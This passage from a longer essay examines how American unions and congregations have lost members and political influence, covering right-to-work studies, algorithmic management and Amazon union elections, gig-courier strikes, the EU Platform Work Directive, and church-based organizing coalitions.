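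Some European governments have been restricting the right to strike too. CEPS's *Who's afraid of picket lines?* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, describes a 2024 Finnish law that limits political strikes to 24 hours, restricts solidarity strikes and fines individual workers who take part in unlawful ones. A general strike as long as the one that defeated the Kapp putsch in 1920 would exceed the 24-hour limit. Italy's transport minister has repeatedly used administrative orders to curb strikes, and in Hungary the Orbán government restricted teachers' right to strike. The commentary treats these measures as a form of democratic backsliding, but it only lists them and doesn't show how many strikes they have prevented.

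### The union hall and the vote

Unions give money to candidates, and their volunteers phone members and drive them to the polls. A steward can explain over lunch what a bill would do to the pension plan. A machinist who has spent years handling grievances has some of the skills a state legislator needs, and his coworkers might campaign for him.

Lainey Newman and Theda Skocpol's *Rust Belt Union Blues* (2023) describes how much unions' political influence once depended on social life in western Pennsylvania. Steelworkers lived near the mills and each other, and their union halls hosted parties and sports as well as meetings. Newman and Skocpol argue that voting Democratic was part of being a good union man, and that a member's neighbors would notice if he didn't. After the mills closed, many halls closed too. The remaining members lived farther apart, while gun clubs and conservative churches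 became more important in the region. Many men who still paid union dues came to vote Republican.

If this is right, union density understates what unions have lost, because it still counts members who never see each other outside work. But steelworkers had other reasons to leave the Democrats, including trade agreements that Democratic presidents had signed, and people asked about the 1960s may remember them as better than they were.

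### Right-to-work laws at the state border

Right-to-work laws cut unions' income by letting workers covered by a union contract decline to pay for it. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, used these laws to test how weaker unions affect politics. They compared counties on either side of a border between a state with such a law and a state without one, from 1980 to 2016. Neighboring counties tend to resemble each other, so a political gap that opens after one state passes the law is probably not due to earlier differences.

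Feigenbaum and colleagues found that after a state adopted a right-to-work law, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in its border counties fell by about 3.5 percentage points, and turnout fell by about 2 points. The Democratic share fell similarly in races for Congress and governor. Unions gave Democrats less money, and likely Democratic voters were less often contacted before elections. Fewer people from working-class jobs served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative.

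Lower turnout can't account for all of the Democrats' 3.5-point loss in vote share. In a county with 100,000 eligible voters, of whom 60,000 vote, half for each party, a 2-point fall in turnout removes 2,000 voters. If all of them are Democrats, the party gets 28,000 of the remaining 58,000 votes, or 48.3 percent, a loss of 1.7 points. The rest of the loss would have to come from people who changed their vote or from a change in who lived there.

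The second possibility is a real problem for the study. *Workers, Wages, and Economic Mobility*, a report from the conservative Manhattan Institute, found that the population of border counties under right-to-work laws grew by 19.1 percentage points more between 1940 and 2010, and that these counties had less child poverty. If newcomers were more Republican than existing residents, migration caused some of the effect. Legislatures that pass these laws may also change other policies that affect elections, such as voting rules. The fall in campaign contacts and union donations is harder to explain that way, so weaker unions probably account for at least part of the lost votes.

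### Whether unions change people or attract them

Union members may vote differently from nonmembers because they were different before they joined. This is less of a problem for unions than for clubs, because most American union members took a job at a workplace that already had a union rather than seeking one out.

John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi's *In the Interest of Others* (2013) examines the union of West Coast dockworkers, which has a long record of political action that brings its members no material gain. On May 1, 2008, its members closed ports along the coast for a day to protest the war in Iraq. Most people take dock jobs because they pay well. Ahlquist and Levi argue that the union's leaders earned members' trust by winning good contracts under rules that made it easy to hold leaders to account, and could then ask them to make sacrifices for strangers. They contrast the union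 with the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, whose well-paid leaders mostly focused on pay and working conditions. The book compares only a few unions, and the dockworkers' union is unusual even among those.

The political scientists Paul Frymer and Jacob Grumbach tested whether union membership affects white workers' racial attitudes. As Equitable Growth's *Labor Day* describes, they first compared white workers of similar age, education, income and gender in a survey of about 30,000 people. Union members were less racially resentful and more supportive of affirmative action. Surveys measure racial resentment with questions such as whether Black Americans would do as well as white people if they tried harder. Frymer and Grumbach then followed the same people over time and found that white workers who joined a union between 2010 and 2016 became less resentful.

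Following the same people over time rules out the possibility that those who joined unions had always been more tolerant. But people who join a union have usually changed jobs, and the new job may also bring new coworkers or a move to another city, which could also explain why they became more tolerant.

*Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022) compares employees' campaign donations before and after votes on whether to form a union. Donations moved toward Democrats after unions won, among managers as well as workers. Few employees donate to campaigns, though, so the result may not hold for those who don't. Researchers also compare workplaces where a union barely won with those where it barely lost, assuming that chance decided the outcome. But Naidu cites evidence that unions lose very close elections more often than chance would predict, which suggests that employers can sometimes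 influence the vote.

### Whom unions left out

For decades many unions refused to admit Black workers, and many treated women badly. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 did not cover farm and domestic work, jobs that many Black people and women held. The Economic Policy Institute acknowledges that Black workers and women often had to use the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to force their way into unions.

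Individual unions shut people out, but the labor movement as a whole enrolled many workers who had little influence elsewhere. Farber, Herbst and colleagues assembled surveys of about 980,000 people, mostly by Gallup, for *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021). They found that at the mid-century peak of union membership, union households were less educated and more likely to be nonwhite than other households.

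The share of union members with a bachelor's degree rose from 18.6 percent in 1983 to 46.5 percent in 2025, according to CEPR. Much of this increase reflects rising education in the whole workforce, but graduates are now slightly overrepresented among union members. Union density has fallen most among less educated and nonwhite workers, although Naidu notes that these are probably the people who most want a union.

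### Since 2025

*The State of the Unions 2026* (Manzo and Bruno 2026) reports that union membership grew by about 410,000 in 2025, the biggest annual gain since 2008. But employment also grew, so density rose only from 9.9 to 10.0 percent, and private-sector density did not change. The government shutdown prevented the collection of October's data, which makes such a small difference harder to trust. State figures are even less reliable. The survey showed a 22 percent drop in Colorado's membership, but a federal economist told HPPR's *What's Working* (2026) that swings of this size were normal there, and union leaders in the state had noticed no such drop.

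Union density among federal employees rose from 29.9 to 31.1 percent in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*, even as President Trump moved to end collective bargaining for more than a million of them. Workers whose jobs were in danger may have joined for protection. Federal density then fell in the last quarter, during widespread layoffs. The Hamilton Project (2026) reports that density among state and local employees fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2025.

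The number of private-sector union elections fell by 30 percent in 2025 from the year before, and the number of workers voting in them fell by 42 percent, according to Center for American Progress figures cited in a Fox News opinion piece, *Workers say 'I like unions, I just don't like my union'*. Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which runs these elections, and for most of 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases, The Spokesman-Review reported in *Union membership edged up in 2025 despite attacks from Trump administration*. In Colorado, where workers have to win a second vote before a contract can require everyone to pay the union, the governor vetoed a bill to end that rule.

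Strikes continued, but they add few union members by themselves. About 460,000 Americans took part in large strikes in 2023, far more than in most recent years, yet union density fell to a record low that year and fell again in 2024. Starbucks workers struck in November 2025, and in February 2026 meatpackers at a JBS plant in Greeley, Colorado, were ready to strike.

Hardy's *Labor unions are growing, but where depends on state politics* quotes Bruno as saying that state policy seems to be the main influence on growth, but by the survey's figures unions grew at roughly the same rate in 2025, around 3 percent, in states with and without right-to-work laws. States without these laws added almost three times as many members, but they already had about three times as many. State law may explain the difference in union density, which is 14 percent in states without right-to-work laws and 5 percent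 in states with them, better than it explains last year's growth.

About seven in ten Americans approve of unions, close to the highest share since the 1960s, and in a 2017 survey nearly half of nonunion private-sector workers said they would vote for one. Private employers have around 125 million employees, so raising private-sector union density by one percentage point would take about 1.25 million more members. In the wave of Starbucks elections that Naidu described in 2022, just over 5,000 workers won a union in six months.

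## Software-managed and scattered workplaces

Before an American union election, organizers have to collect workers' signatures, and they usually have to find those workers themselves. The employer does not have to give them a list of names, addresses and phone numbers until an election is going ahead, so they rely on workers who know one another.

A steel mill or packing plant made organizing fairly easy. People worked beside each other for years and learned who would keep a secret. They shared the same heat and the same pay scale, so they often had the same complaints. They could see their supervisor and knew when he had left the room. Nearly everybody worked for one company, so it was clear who belonged to the group and who would have to bargain with it.

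In *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research on management by software, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) note that assembly lines kept workers at their stations and made it harder to chat, so workers found places to talk in bathrooms and corridors. Many workers now don't share a building where they could meet like this.

### Contractors, schedules and turnover

In *The Fissured Workplace* (2014), the economist David Weil described how large companies had handed work to contractors, franchisees and staffing agencies while keeping control over how it was done. A hotel housekeeper might work for a staffing agency, take orders from a management company and clean rooms in a hotel that carries a famous chain's name. A union can bargain with the agency, but the agency has little money and may lose the contract to a cheaper nonunion rival.

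Amazon delivers many of its packages through contractors. In April 2023, 84 drivers in Palmdale, California, joined the Teamsters, and the contractor that employed them recognized the union. Amazon ended the firm's contract, saying it had already decided to do so because of poor performance. The drivers wore Amazon uniforms and followed routes Amazon set, but Amazon said it was not their employer and would not bargain.

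Janitors in Los Angeles found a way around this problem. Building owners had switched to nonunion cleaning contractors in the 1980s. The Service Employees International Union put pressure on the owners, who had the money, and tried to organize all the contractors in a district at once so that none could undercut the rest. A 1990 strike in the Century City office district won a contract. The campaign needed years of work by a national union's paid staff, which few groups of subcontracted workers can count on.

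Changing schedules scatter even people who share an employer. Suppose a shop has 60 workers and puts 10 on each shift. With fixed shifts, a worker sees the same nine people every day. If software reshuffles the shifts each week, she works with any given colleague about once every six or seven shifts. She eventually meets everyone, but she takes much longer to learn whom she can trust.

High turnover does more damage. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Amazon had been losing about 3 percent of its hourly workers every week before the pandemic. If 300 of a warehouse's 1,000 workers sign union cards and then leave at that rate, only about 136 of them will still work there six months later. New hires leave at higher rates, so a campaign that starts with long-serving workers should lose fewer signers.

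Remote work removes the shared building, but its effect on organizing depends on who the workers are. Technology staff at *The New York Times*, many of them working from home, voted 404 to 88 for a union in 2022 and struck for a week in 2024. They had steady jobs, a single employer and video calls with the same colleagues. Their case suggests that workers can organize without a shared building if they stay in touch for long enough. However, the employer usually owns the online workplace, and since 2019 American labor law has generally let companies bar workers from using company email to organize.

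### Management by software, step by step

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Kellogg and colleagues collected examples from ride-hailing, warehouses, hospitals and offices, most of them from before 2020.

The first step in managing workers by software is assigning the work. Uber offered drivers trips without showing the destination, so they couldn't judge whether a trip was worth taking. Food delivery platforms showed each courier only some of the available shifts. A dockworker who thinks the foreman favors his friends can watch whom he picks, but a courier at home can't see which shifts other couriers were offered.

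Employers then monitor the work. Uber recorded how its drivers braked and accelerated. In one large warehouse, a handheld scanner tracked whether workers were late or searched the wrong bin, and alerted a manager if a worker's score stayed low. Some companies have also analyzed which employees talk to each other, partly to "spot communication that may threaten the company." An employer with this information may notice before the union does that a few people have become unusually popular.

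Customers often rate the workers, and on several platforms workers with low ratings get fewer jobs or less visible profiles. A driver who thinks a rating is unfair has no supervisor to argue with and can no longer talk to the passenger.

Pay can change by the hour, with bonuses at busy times and places. Uber drivers found these higher rates erratic and unreliable. The legal scholar Veena Dubal has argued that platforms can also pay people different amounts for similar work. If they do, workers who compare earnings may conclude that some of them are luckier or smarter, whereas mill workers could compare their pay with a posted scale.

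The last step is deactivation, in which the company shuts a worker out of the app. Uber did this to drivers whose ratings or acceptance rates were too low, and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who kept bidding for projects without winning any. Kellogg and colleagues point out that platforms can find replacements far faster than older employers could. Couriers also don't work side by side as people on an assembly line do, so they don't notice when one of them is removed.

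Platforms can also keep workers from finding each other. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks, each worker appeared as a string of letters and numbers and couldn't contact other workers through the site. Workers also couldn't rate clients, though clients could rate them. To share the kind of information that factory workers can exchange over lunch, they needed outside help. Two researchers built a separate tool, Turkopticon, which has let workers review clients since 2008.

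Such software has spread well beyond platforms. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of employers in the United States, Japan and four European countries. Ninety percent of American firms and 79 percent of European ones used these tools, according to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, a blog post about the survey. These shares probably overstate how drastic the practice is, because the OECD's 15 categories include allocating schedules and monitoring working time. Tools for evaluating workers, such as those that set targets or sanction poor performance, were very common only in the United States, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*. Managers were also concerned about unclear accountability, so even they may not know who is responsible for a decision made with software.

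### Amazon's union elections

In 2021, workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted 1,798 to 738 against joining the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. The sociologist Teke Wiggin studied the campaign using National Labor Relations Board records and dozens of interviews with workers. His 2025 article is the first academic study of how Amazon used its management software against a union, according to Boguslaw (2025) in *The American Prospect*, a magazine sympathetic to unions.

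Amazon sent anti-union messages to the devices that directed people's work, along with questions that workers thought were meant to identify union supporters. It also sent messages through the app that workers used for overtime offers, shift changes and pay records, so they couldn't safely ignore the app. Staff scanned workers at compulsory meetings, which reminded the workers that the company had their disciplinary records at hand.

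Amazon also made the job easier for a while. It relaxed enforcement of its quotas, stopped automatically firing people who missed them, and sent human resources managers onto the floor to answer complaints that the system was robotic. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting." A company that keeps its quotas in software can loosen them throughout a warehouse at once and tighten them again after the vote, without having to persuade each foreman to go easy.

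Workers had formed Facebook groups to complain and share ways of avoiding Amazon's monitoring. The company watched more than 43 of these groups, most nominally private, and sorted posts that mentioned complaints or planned strikes. *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a paper by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove organizers "algorithmic unionbusting" and acknowledges that it can be hard to pin down.

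The union might have lost at Bessemer even without the system, so that one election doesn't prove the system works, although Boguslaw treats it as proof. Amazon's other elections give some idea of how much the outcome can vary when the employer and much of the technology stay the same.

| Amazon warehouse | Year | For the union | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessemer, Alabama | 2021 | 738 | 1,798 | 29% |
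| Bessemer, second vote | 2022 | 875 | 993 | 47% |
| JFK8, New York | 2022 | 2,654 | 2,131 | 55% |
| LDJ5, New York | 2022 | 380 | 618 | 38% |
| Garner, North Carolina | 2025 | 829 | 2,447 | 25% |

The second Bessemer vote was so close that more than 400 disputed ballots could have changed the result, and officials later ordered a third election.

The Amazon Labor Union won its election at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, with almost no money. Its president, Chris Smalls, had worked there until Amazon fired him in March 2020, the day he led a walkout over pandemic safety. He and other organizers spent months at the bus stop outside, where workers on every shift had to wait, and offered them food. Turnover hurt the campaign. The union withdrew its first petition in November 2021 because it had too few valid signatures, and Smalls said many signers no longer worked there.

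The organizers got better access to the building in December 2021, when Amazon settled a case with the labor board and dropped a rule that had kept workers from staying on site more than 15 minutes before or after a shift. Union supporters could now spend their days off in the break rooms, and by the time of the vote they had met many of their coworkers in person. Amazon meanwhile held compulsory meetings and sent messages, much as it had in Alabama.

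JFK8 shows that workers can win an election under close electronic monitoring, though New York also has far more union members than Alabama. A month later the same union lost at LDJ5, across the street. Amazon refused to bargain at JFK8, and three years after the vote the workers still had no contract. In North Carolina, another worker-led group raised money through GoFundMe and T-shirt sales. According to an organizer's account in SAPIENS, *Inside Amazon's Union-Busting Tactics*, Amazon had spent more than $17 million on outside consultants in two years, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the spending.

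### Couriers who logged off together

Food couriers have no warehouse or break room, and most are officially independent contractors, but they have repeatedly gone on strike. *Riders on the Storm* (Tassinari and Maccarrone, 2020) studies two of the earliest cases, at Deliveroo in London and Brighton and at Foodora in Turin, Italy.

In August 2016 Deliveroo announced that it would pay London riders by the delivery instead of by the hour. About 150 moped drivers gathered outside its head office, and many cyclists soon joined them. Hundreds of couriers logged out of the app in a stoppage that lasted on and off for six days. Deliveroo agreed to make the new system an optional trial, with one month of guaranteed wages.

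Foodora's riders in Turin struck that October, also after the company switched from hourly pay to payment by delivery. Nearly three-quarters of its roughly 300 riders had already signed a letter asking for better terms. The strikers logged off together and asked customers to boycott the app. Foodora raised the fee per delivery and offered discounts on bike repairs, but it refused to restore hourly pay or treat riders as employees. It also did not renew the contracts of some of the most active strikers.

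The riders had met at the squares and busy restaurants where they waited for orders. No manager was present, because the company managed them through the app. The riders swapped phone numbers and later used the same places to hold meetings and hand out leaflets. In Brighton, a shortage of orders helped start the protests, because riders with nothing to deliver spent more time together.

Group chats did a similar job. Riders had joined them to sort out shifts and practical problems, then began using them to complain. When they saw others describe the same drop in earnings, they realized the problem was shared. They then set up their own WhatsApp groups, where they also helped each other with punctures and accidents. In London, Brazilian moped drivers, who already knew each other through their community, played a key part in the first protests.

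The app gave workers in both cities a shared grievance because the company changed the terms for the whole workforce. Workers who would never have compared their ratings could all see that hourly pay was ending. This suggests that a platform that adjusts pay person by person would be harder to strike against than one that announces a new rate for everyone. Interviewees in Brighton thought Deliveroo had learned a similar lesson, since it began giving moped drivers more orders after the first protests and their complaints died down. Riders also reported bonuses timed to coincide with planned strikes.

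Interviewees estimated that only 15 to 25 percent of the workforce took part, which in Turin would be 45 to 75 people. Regular riders were more likely to join than occasional ones. High turnover then diluted the core group, and companies could more easily divide riders who didn't know each other. Plough's *Building Solidarity in Europe's Gig Economy* (2025) reports that most couriers' time in the job is measured in months. Tassinari and Maccarrone openly sympathized with the riders and mostly interviewed people who had taken part, so their study provides little evidence about why most riders stayed out. They also chose only cities where strikes had happened, as the early studies of the 1960 sit-ins did.

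Surveys reach people who haven't protested. Maffie surveyed 450 ride-hail drivers for *The Role of Digital Communities in Organizing Gig Workers*. Those who interacted more often with other drivers in online communities thought more highly of what unions could achieve and were more interested in joining a drivers' association. But drivers who already liked unions may have sought out these communities, and interest in an association takes much less commitment than going on strike for one.

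*From Independent Contractors* (2020) describes how Rideshare Drivers United built an organization of Los Angeles drivers. The group found drivers through cheap social media advertisements, then kept in touch through text messages, an organizing app and in-person meetings. In March 2019 Uber cut the rate it paid drivers there from 80 cents a mile to 60, and the group called a strike.

Drivers may also organize without becoming close friends. Just Tech's *Orchestrated Alliance* (2025) reports that drivers in New York build connections through their shared position. In offices, by contrast, trust between coworkers can tie people more tightly to an unequal workplace. But drivers' groups do not always oppose the company. *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (2023), a study of motorcycle taxi drivers in Indonesia, found solidarity among them but also exploitation and co-option.

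### Platform work and the right to bargain

Deliveroo's British riders kept organizing after 2016, but they couldn't force the company to bargain. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were not in an employment relationship for the purpose of bargaining rights, largely because they could send someone else to do their deliveries. Deliveroo had signed an agreement with a different union, the GMB, in 2022.

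The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for platform workers to show that they are employees. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes employment, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that what people do matters more than what their contracts call them. For existing contracts, the presumption applies only from December 2, 2026.

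The directive also bars platforms from monitoring workers' private conversations or trying to predict whether they will join a union, and requires them to consult workers' representatives before substantially changing their automated systems. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other, which, if companies comply, would replace some of what the waiting points and WhatsApp groups provided. Workers can ask for a human to review significant decisions, so couriers would again be able to dispute them with a person.

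Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had reported that no country had fully adopted the directive. The three countries may have acted in between, or the two reports may define full adoption differently.

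On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively," according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delay on a different directive. Employers' groups have asked the EU to weaken the rules, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that it will.

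Enforcement can take years, as it did in Spain, where a 2021 law presumed that delivery riders were employees. Deliveroo left the country that year, but Glovo, another delivery company, kept using self-employed riders until it announced at the end of 2024, after heavy fines, that it would hire them.

American drivers have had to take a different route because federal labor law gives independent contractors no right to bargain, and antitrust law can treat contractors who agree on prices as a cartel. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that a Seattle law letting drivers bargain was not exempt from antitrust law. States can avoid this problem if they supervise the bargaining themselves.

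Massachusetts voters approved such a system in November 2024, by about 54 to 46 percent. Drivers can choose a union to bargain statewide with Uber, Lyft and similar companies while remaining contractors. The law counts only "active" drivers, the roughly half who completed more than the median number of trips in the past six months. A union can represent all drivers if it signs up 25 percent of the active ones, or roughly one driver in eight.

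This rule suits a workforce in which a small core does much of the work and many others come and go. Once a union has signed up 5 percent of active drivers, it can also get drivers' contact details from the companies, so organizers don't have to find most of them at airports and petrol stations. But if the companies refuse its demands, a union with so few signatures still has to persuade the other drivers to back it.

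California's version took effect in January 2026 and covers about 800,000 drivers. A union there needs support from 30 percent of active drivers to win recognition. Neither state's law covers food couriers.

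## Falling congregation membership and what it takes away

Congregations can give people who work alone, such as couriers, a group they see every week. For most of the twentieth century, about seven in ten Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or other house of worship, far more than belonged to any other kind of association. Gallup put the share at 45 percent in 2023, down from 70 percent in 1999. If it were still 70 percent, congregations would have about 65 million more members, more than four times the membership of all American unions.

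### Belief, affiliation, membership and attendance

Surveys measure belief, affiliation, membership and attendance separately, and belief has declined less than membership. A woman can believe in God and call herself a Methodist without knowing anyone at her nearest Methodist church. If her plant closes, she won't be able to reach anyone through her beliefs alone.

| What people say | Earlier | Later |
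|---|---|---|
| Believe in God or a universal spirit | 92% (2007) | 83% (2023–24) |
| Identify as Christian | 78% (2007) | 62% (2023–24) |
| Belong to a house of worship | 70% (1999) | 45% (2023) |
| Attended a service in the past week | 44% (2000) | 32% (2023) |

The first two rows come from Pew's Religious Landscape Studies, which each surveyed more than 35,000 adults, and the last two from Gallup.

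Congregation membership was 73 percent when Gallup first asked in 1937 and fell below half for the first time in 2020, to 47 percent. Part of the decline came from a rise in the share of adults with no religion, from about 8 percent around 1999 to 21 percent around 2019. Membership also fell among people with a religion over that period, from 73 to 60 percent. If their rate had stayed at 73 percent, about 58 percent of all adults would have been members around 2019, instead of 49 percent.

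Pew found a lower membership rate, 37 percent, in 2023–24. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues explain in *Religious attendance and congregational involvement* (2025) that people report more churchgoing on the phone than online or on paper, and the same may be true of membership. Monthly attendance in Pew's surveys fell from 50 percent in 2014 to 33 percent, but they warn against reading much into that drop because Pew has switched from phone to mostly online and paper surveys. In Pew's phone surveys alone, monthly attendance fell from 54 percent in 2007 to 45 percent in 2018–19.

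Time diaries show fewer people in church than either pollster does. In the American Time Use Survey, the share of adults who attended a service on the Sunday they were asked about was 21 percent in 2019, 14 percent in 2021 and 17 percent in 2024. Some people now watch from home, which helps those too sick to attend, but people watching a livestream aren't asked to stay afterward and help with chores such as stacking chairs.

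The fall in Christian affiliation has slowed. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* reports that the Christian share has been fairly stable since 2019, and its *Religion Holds Steady in America* found no clear change by 2025. A survey of 40,000 adults by the polling organization PRRI (2026) found no sign that more people are returning to church. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels*, however, reports that the share of Americans with no religion reached a new high of 24 percent in 2025.

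The plateau may not last. Among adults aged 18 to 24, 26 percent are former Christians and only 5 percent are converts to Christianity. Pew also notes that no recent generation has become more religious as it aged, so churches can't count on people coming back once they have children.

### Smaller congregations

American congregations have shrunk more than they have closed. In Faith Communities Today, a large survey, median attendance at weekly worship fell from 137 in 2000 to 65 in 2020. Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptist Convention, estimated that about 4,500 Protestant churches closed in 2019 and 3,000 opened. An earlier study based on the National Congregations Study, a survey run by the sociologist Mark Chaves, found that only about 1 percent of congregations closed each year, a very low rate for any kind of organization.

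A church of 65 people can give nearly every willing adult a job to do, but it may not be able to pay a full-time minister. Many small churches have a minister with a second job. A pastor who drives a school bus during the week doesn't have the independence from outside employers that helped Black ministers speak out in the civil rights movement.

Most churchgoers attend congregations larger than the typical one. The median congregation in the 2018–19 National Congregations Study had about 70 regular participants, but the average churchgoer attended one with about 360. Larger churches can afford staff to do work that members would otherwise do, though many also run small groups where people get to know each other.

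### Religion in Europe

Americans used to be unusually religious for people in a rich country. In a 2025 analysis for Gallup, Vigers and Ray found that religion is now about as important in Americans' daily lives as it is in Ireland, Poland or Italy. The share of Americans who call it important fell from 66 percent in 2015 to 49 percent in 2025. The median for OECD countries was 36 percent in 2024, according to Gallup findings reprinted in Hinduism Today.

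In parts of northern Europe, people stay members of churches they rarely visit. About 70 percent of Danes belong to the national church, mostly because their parents had them baptized, but only a few percent attend on a typical Sunday. Denmark also has large unions and busy sports clubs, so a country can keep a strong organizational base while its churches are nearly empty. But Danes built those groups over a century or more, whereas American congregations are losing members when unions are already weak.

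### Practice in speaking and running meetings

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady asked about 2,500 Americans whether they had written a letter, helped make decisions at a meeting, planned a meeting or given a speech, and whether they had done so at work, in an organization or at church. They called these civic skills because people who practice them find it easier to take part in politics. Some jobs offer little chance to practice them. A meat cutter, for example, can work for thirty years without having to chair a meeting.

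Work taught civic skills to more people than church did, but mostly to people with good jobs. In churches, members with low incomes got about as much practice as richer members. Verba and his co-authors concluded that American blue-collar workers were more likely to practice these skills in a church than in a union, simply because many more of them belonged to a church.

Protestants reported getting much more practice at church than Catholics, whose parishes are larger and leave more to the priest. This partly explained why Latinos, who were mostly Catholic, got less practice there than Black Americans, who were mostly Protestant.

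These are self-reports, and people who already enjoy public speaking are more likely to volunteer to read the lesson. But a congregation can also develop skills in shy members. If nobody else will keep the accounts, the pastor asks one of them, and after a few years she can explain a budget to a room full of people.

The people with the fewest chances to learn these skills at work have also been leaving church fastest. The sociologist W. Bradford Wilcox and his colleagues compared white Americans aged 25 to 44 in the 1970s and the 2000s. The share who attended services at least monthly fell from 51 to 46 percent among college graduates, from 50 to 37 percent among people who had finished only high school, and from 38 to 23 percent among those who hadn't finished it. The gap that Verba and his co-authors thought churches helped to close has probably widened since.

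### Friends at church

Religious Americans volunteer, give money and join local groups more than other Americans do. In *American Grace* (2010), Putnam and the political scientist David Campbell looked for the reason using a survey of about 3,100 people, many of whom they interviewed again a year later. Beliefs about God or the afterlife explained almost none of the difference. Having close friends in the congregation, belonging to a small group there and talking about religion with friends and family explained most of it. They estimated that an atheist whose wife draws him into church life is more likely to volunteer at a soup kitchen than a devout believer who prays alone.

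This matches the finding from Hong Kong, where students kept marching if enough of their classmates had also been paid to march. But Putnam and Campbell could not assign people friends, so some of the difference may come from the sort of person who makes friends at church. They tried to allow for this by comparing church friends with friends in general, and church friends were the better predictor.

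If members of a congregation turn up to help mainly because of the friendships they form there, figures for belief and affiliation are a poor measure of what towns have lost. A person who stops attending but still calls herself a Christian counts as affiliated, yet she would have lost most of what made her likely to turn up when someone asked.

### When shops opened on Sundays

Most evidence that churchgoing makes people more active in public life could also be explained by active people being more likely to go to church. The repeal of Sunday trading laws offers a way around this problem. Many states once had "blue laws" that kept shops closed on Sundays or limited what they could sell. In Arkansas, for example, a shop could sell film and flashbulbs on a Sunday but not a camera. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that such laws needed a sensible basis for what they banned, courts and legislatures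 struck them down or repealed them at different times, often for reasons that had little to do with religion.

Gruber and Hungerman (2006), in *The Church vs. the Mall*, compared ten states that repealed their blue laws between 1973 and 1998 with six that left theirs unchanged. A general decline in churchgoing should have affected both groups equally, so an extra fall after repeal suggests that Sunday shopping was the cause. Average attendance, measured on a scale from never to several times a week, fell by about 5 percent, and the share of people who attended every week fell by about 15 percent. Hardly anyone seems to have quit altogether, and attendance had not started falling faster in the two years before repeal. Religious giving fell by 13 percent, or about $109 per person a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Maybe 'blue laws' weren't so bad*, though that result depends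 on only three states that changed their laws.

Gruber and Hungerman then joined the political scientist Alan Gerber to see whether people also voted less. *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote* (Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman 2008) used county results from presidential elections between 1952 and 2000. After repeal, the share of the population that voted fell by about 1 percentage point, with no sign of a drop in the election before. The estimate was similar without eight western states that had no such laws in those years.

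Turnout fell by only about one point, but most people's habits didn't change when the shops opened, and repeal cut average attendance by only about two and a half weeks a year. If each extra week of attendance has the same effect, a person who attends every week is about 20 points more likely to vote than she would be if she never went. That figure extrapolates far beyond the change in the data, and the 1-point estimate is itself uncertain, since a drop that large could appear by chance up to one time in ten. Sunday opening also gave some people Sunday shifts, which could have left them with less time for friends and politics, so lower attendance may not explain the whole drop.

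A newer study by Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom supports the first step. It found that repeal cut weekly attendance among middle-aged Americans by 5 to 10 percentage points, a result that holds up against recent criticism of the statistical method. But falling attendance doesn't determine turnout. The 2020 presidential election had the highest turnout in more than a century, when church membership had just dropped below half. A polarized contest can bring out voters who belong to no group.

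### Congregations that organize together

A single congregation, like the one in Lexington, has little power over a company or a city government, so congregations in some cities have formed coalitions. Much of their method comes from the Industrial Areas Foundation, which the organizer Saul Alinsky founded in Chicago in 1940.

Each congregation pays dues to the coalition, which hires a professional organizer. The organizer trains members to talk at length, one on one, with others in their congregations about what worries them. The members then pick a widely shared problem that somebody has the power to fix, and find out who that is. They invite the official to a public meeting, where he faces hundreds or thousands of people and has to say yes or no to a specific request. Each congregation promises to bring a certain number of people. A member may go mainly because a friend from her Bible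 study is counting on her. The official can see how many voters he would disappoint by saying no.

Richard Wood and Brad Fulton counted 189 such coalitions in 2011, up from 133 in 1999. About 3,500 congregations belonged to them, only around 1 percent of those in the United States. More than half of the coalitions' board members were not white, so they create bridging ties that most single congregations lack.

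In Baltimore, a coalition of mostly Black churches worked with a public employees' union to win a 1994 law that made city contractors pay a living wage, the first of its kind in the country. In San Antonio, a coalition of mainly Mexican American Catholic parishes won drainage and street paving for neighborhoods that used to flood. After Levi Strauss closed a plant there in 1990 and laid off more than 1,000 workers, that coalition and a sister group persuaded the city and state to fund a job training program, Project QUEST. In a later randomized trial, people offered a place were earning about $5,000 more a year after nine years than people who weren't.

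The plant stayed closed. The trial shows that the training worked, but not that a coalition of churches was needed to get it. Scholars have also tended to study successful coalitions. Still, San Antonio's laid-off garment workers gained something lasting, long after the company had any reason to talk to them.

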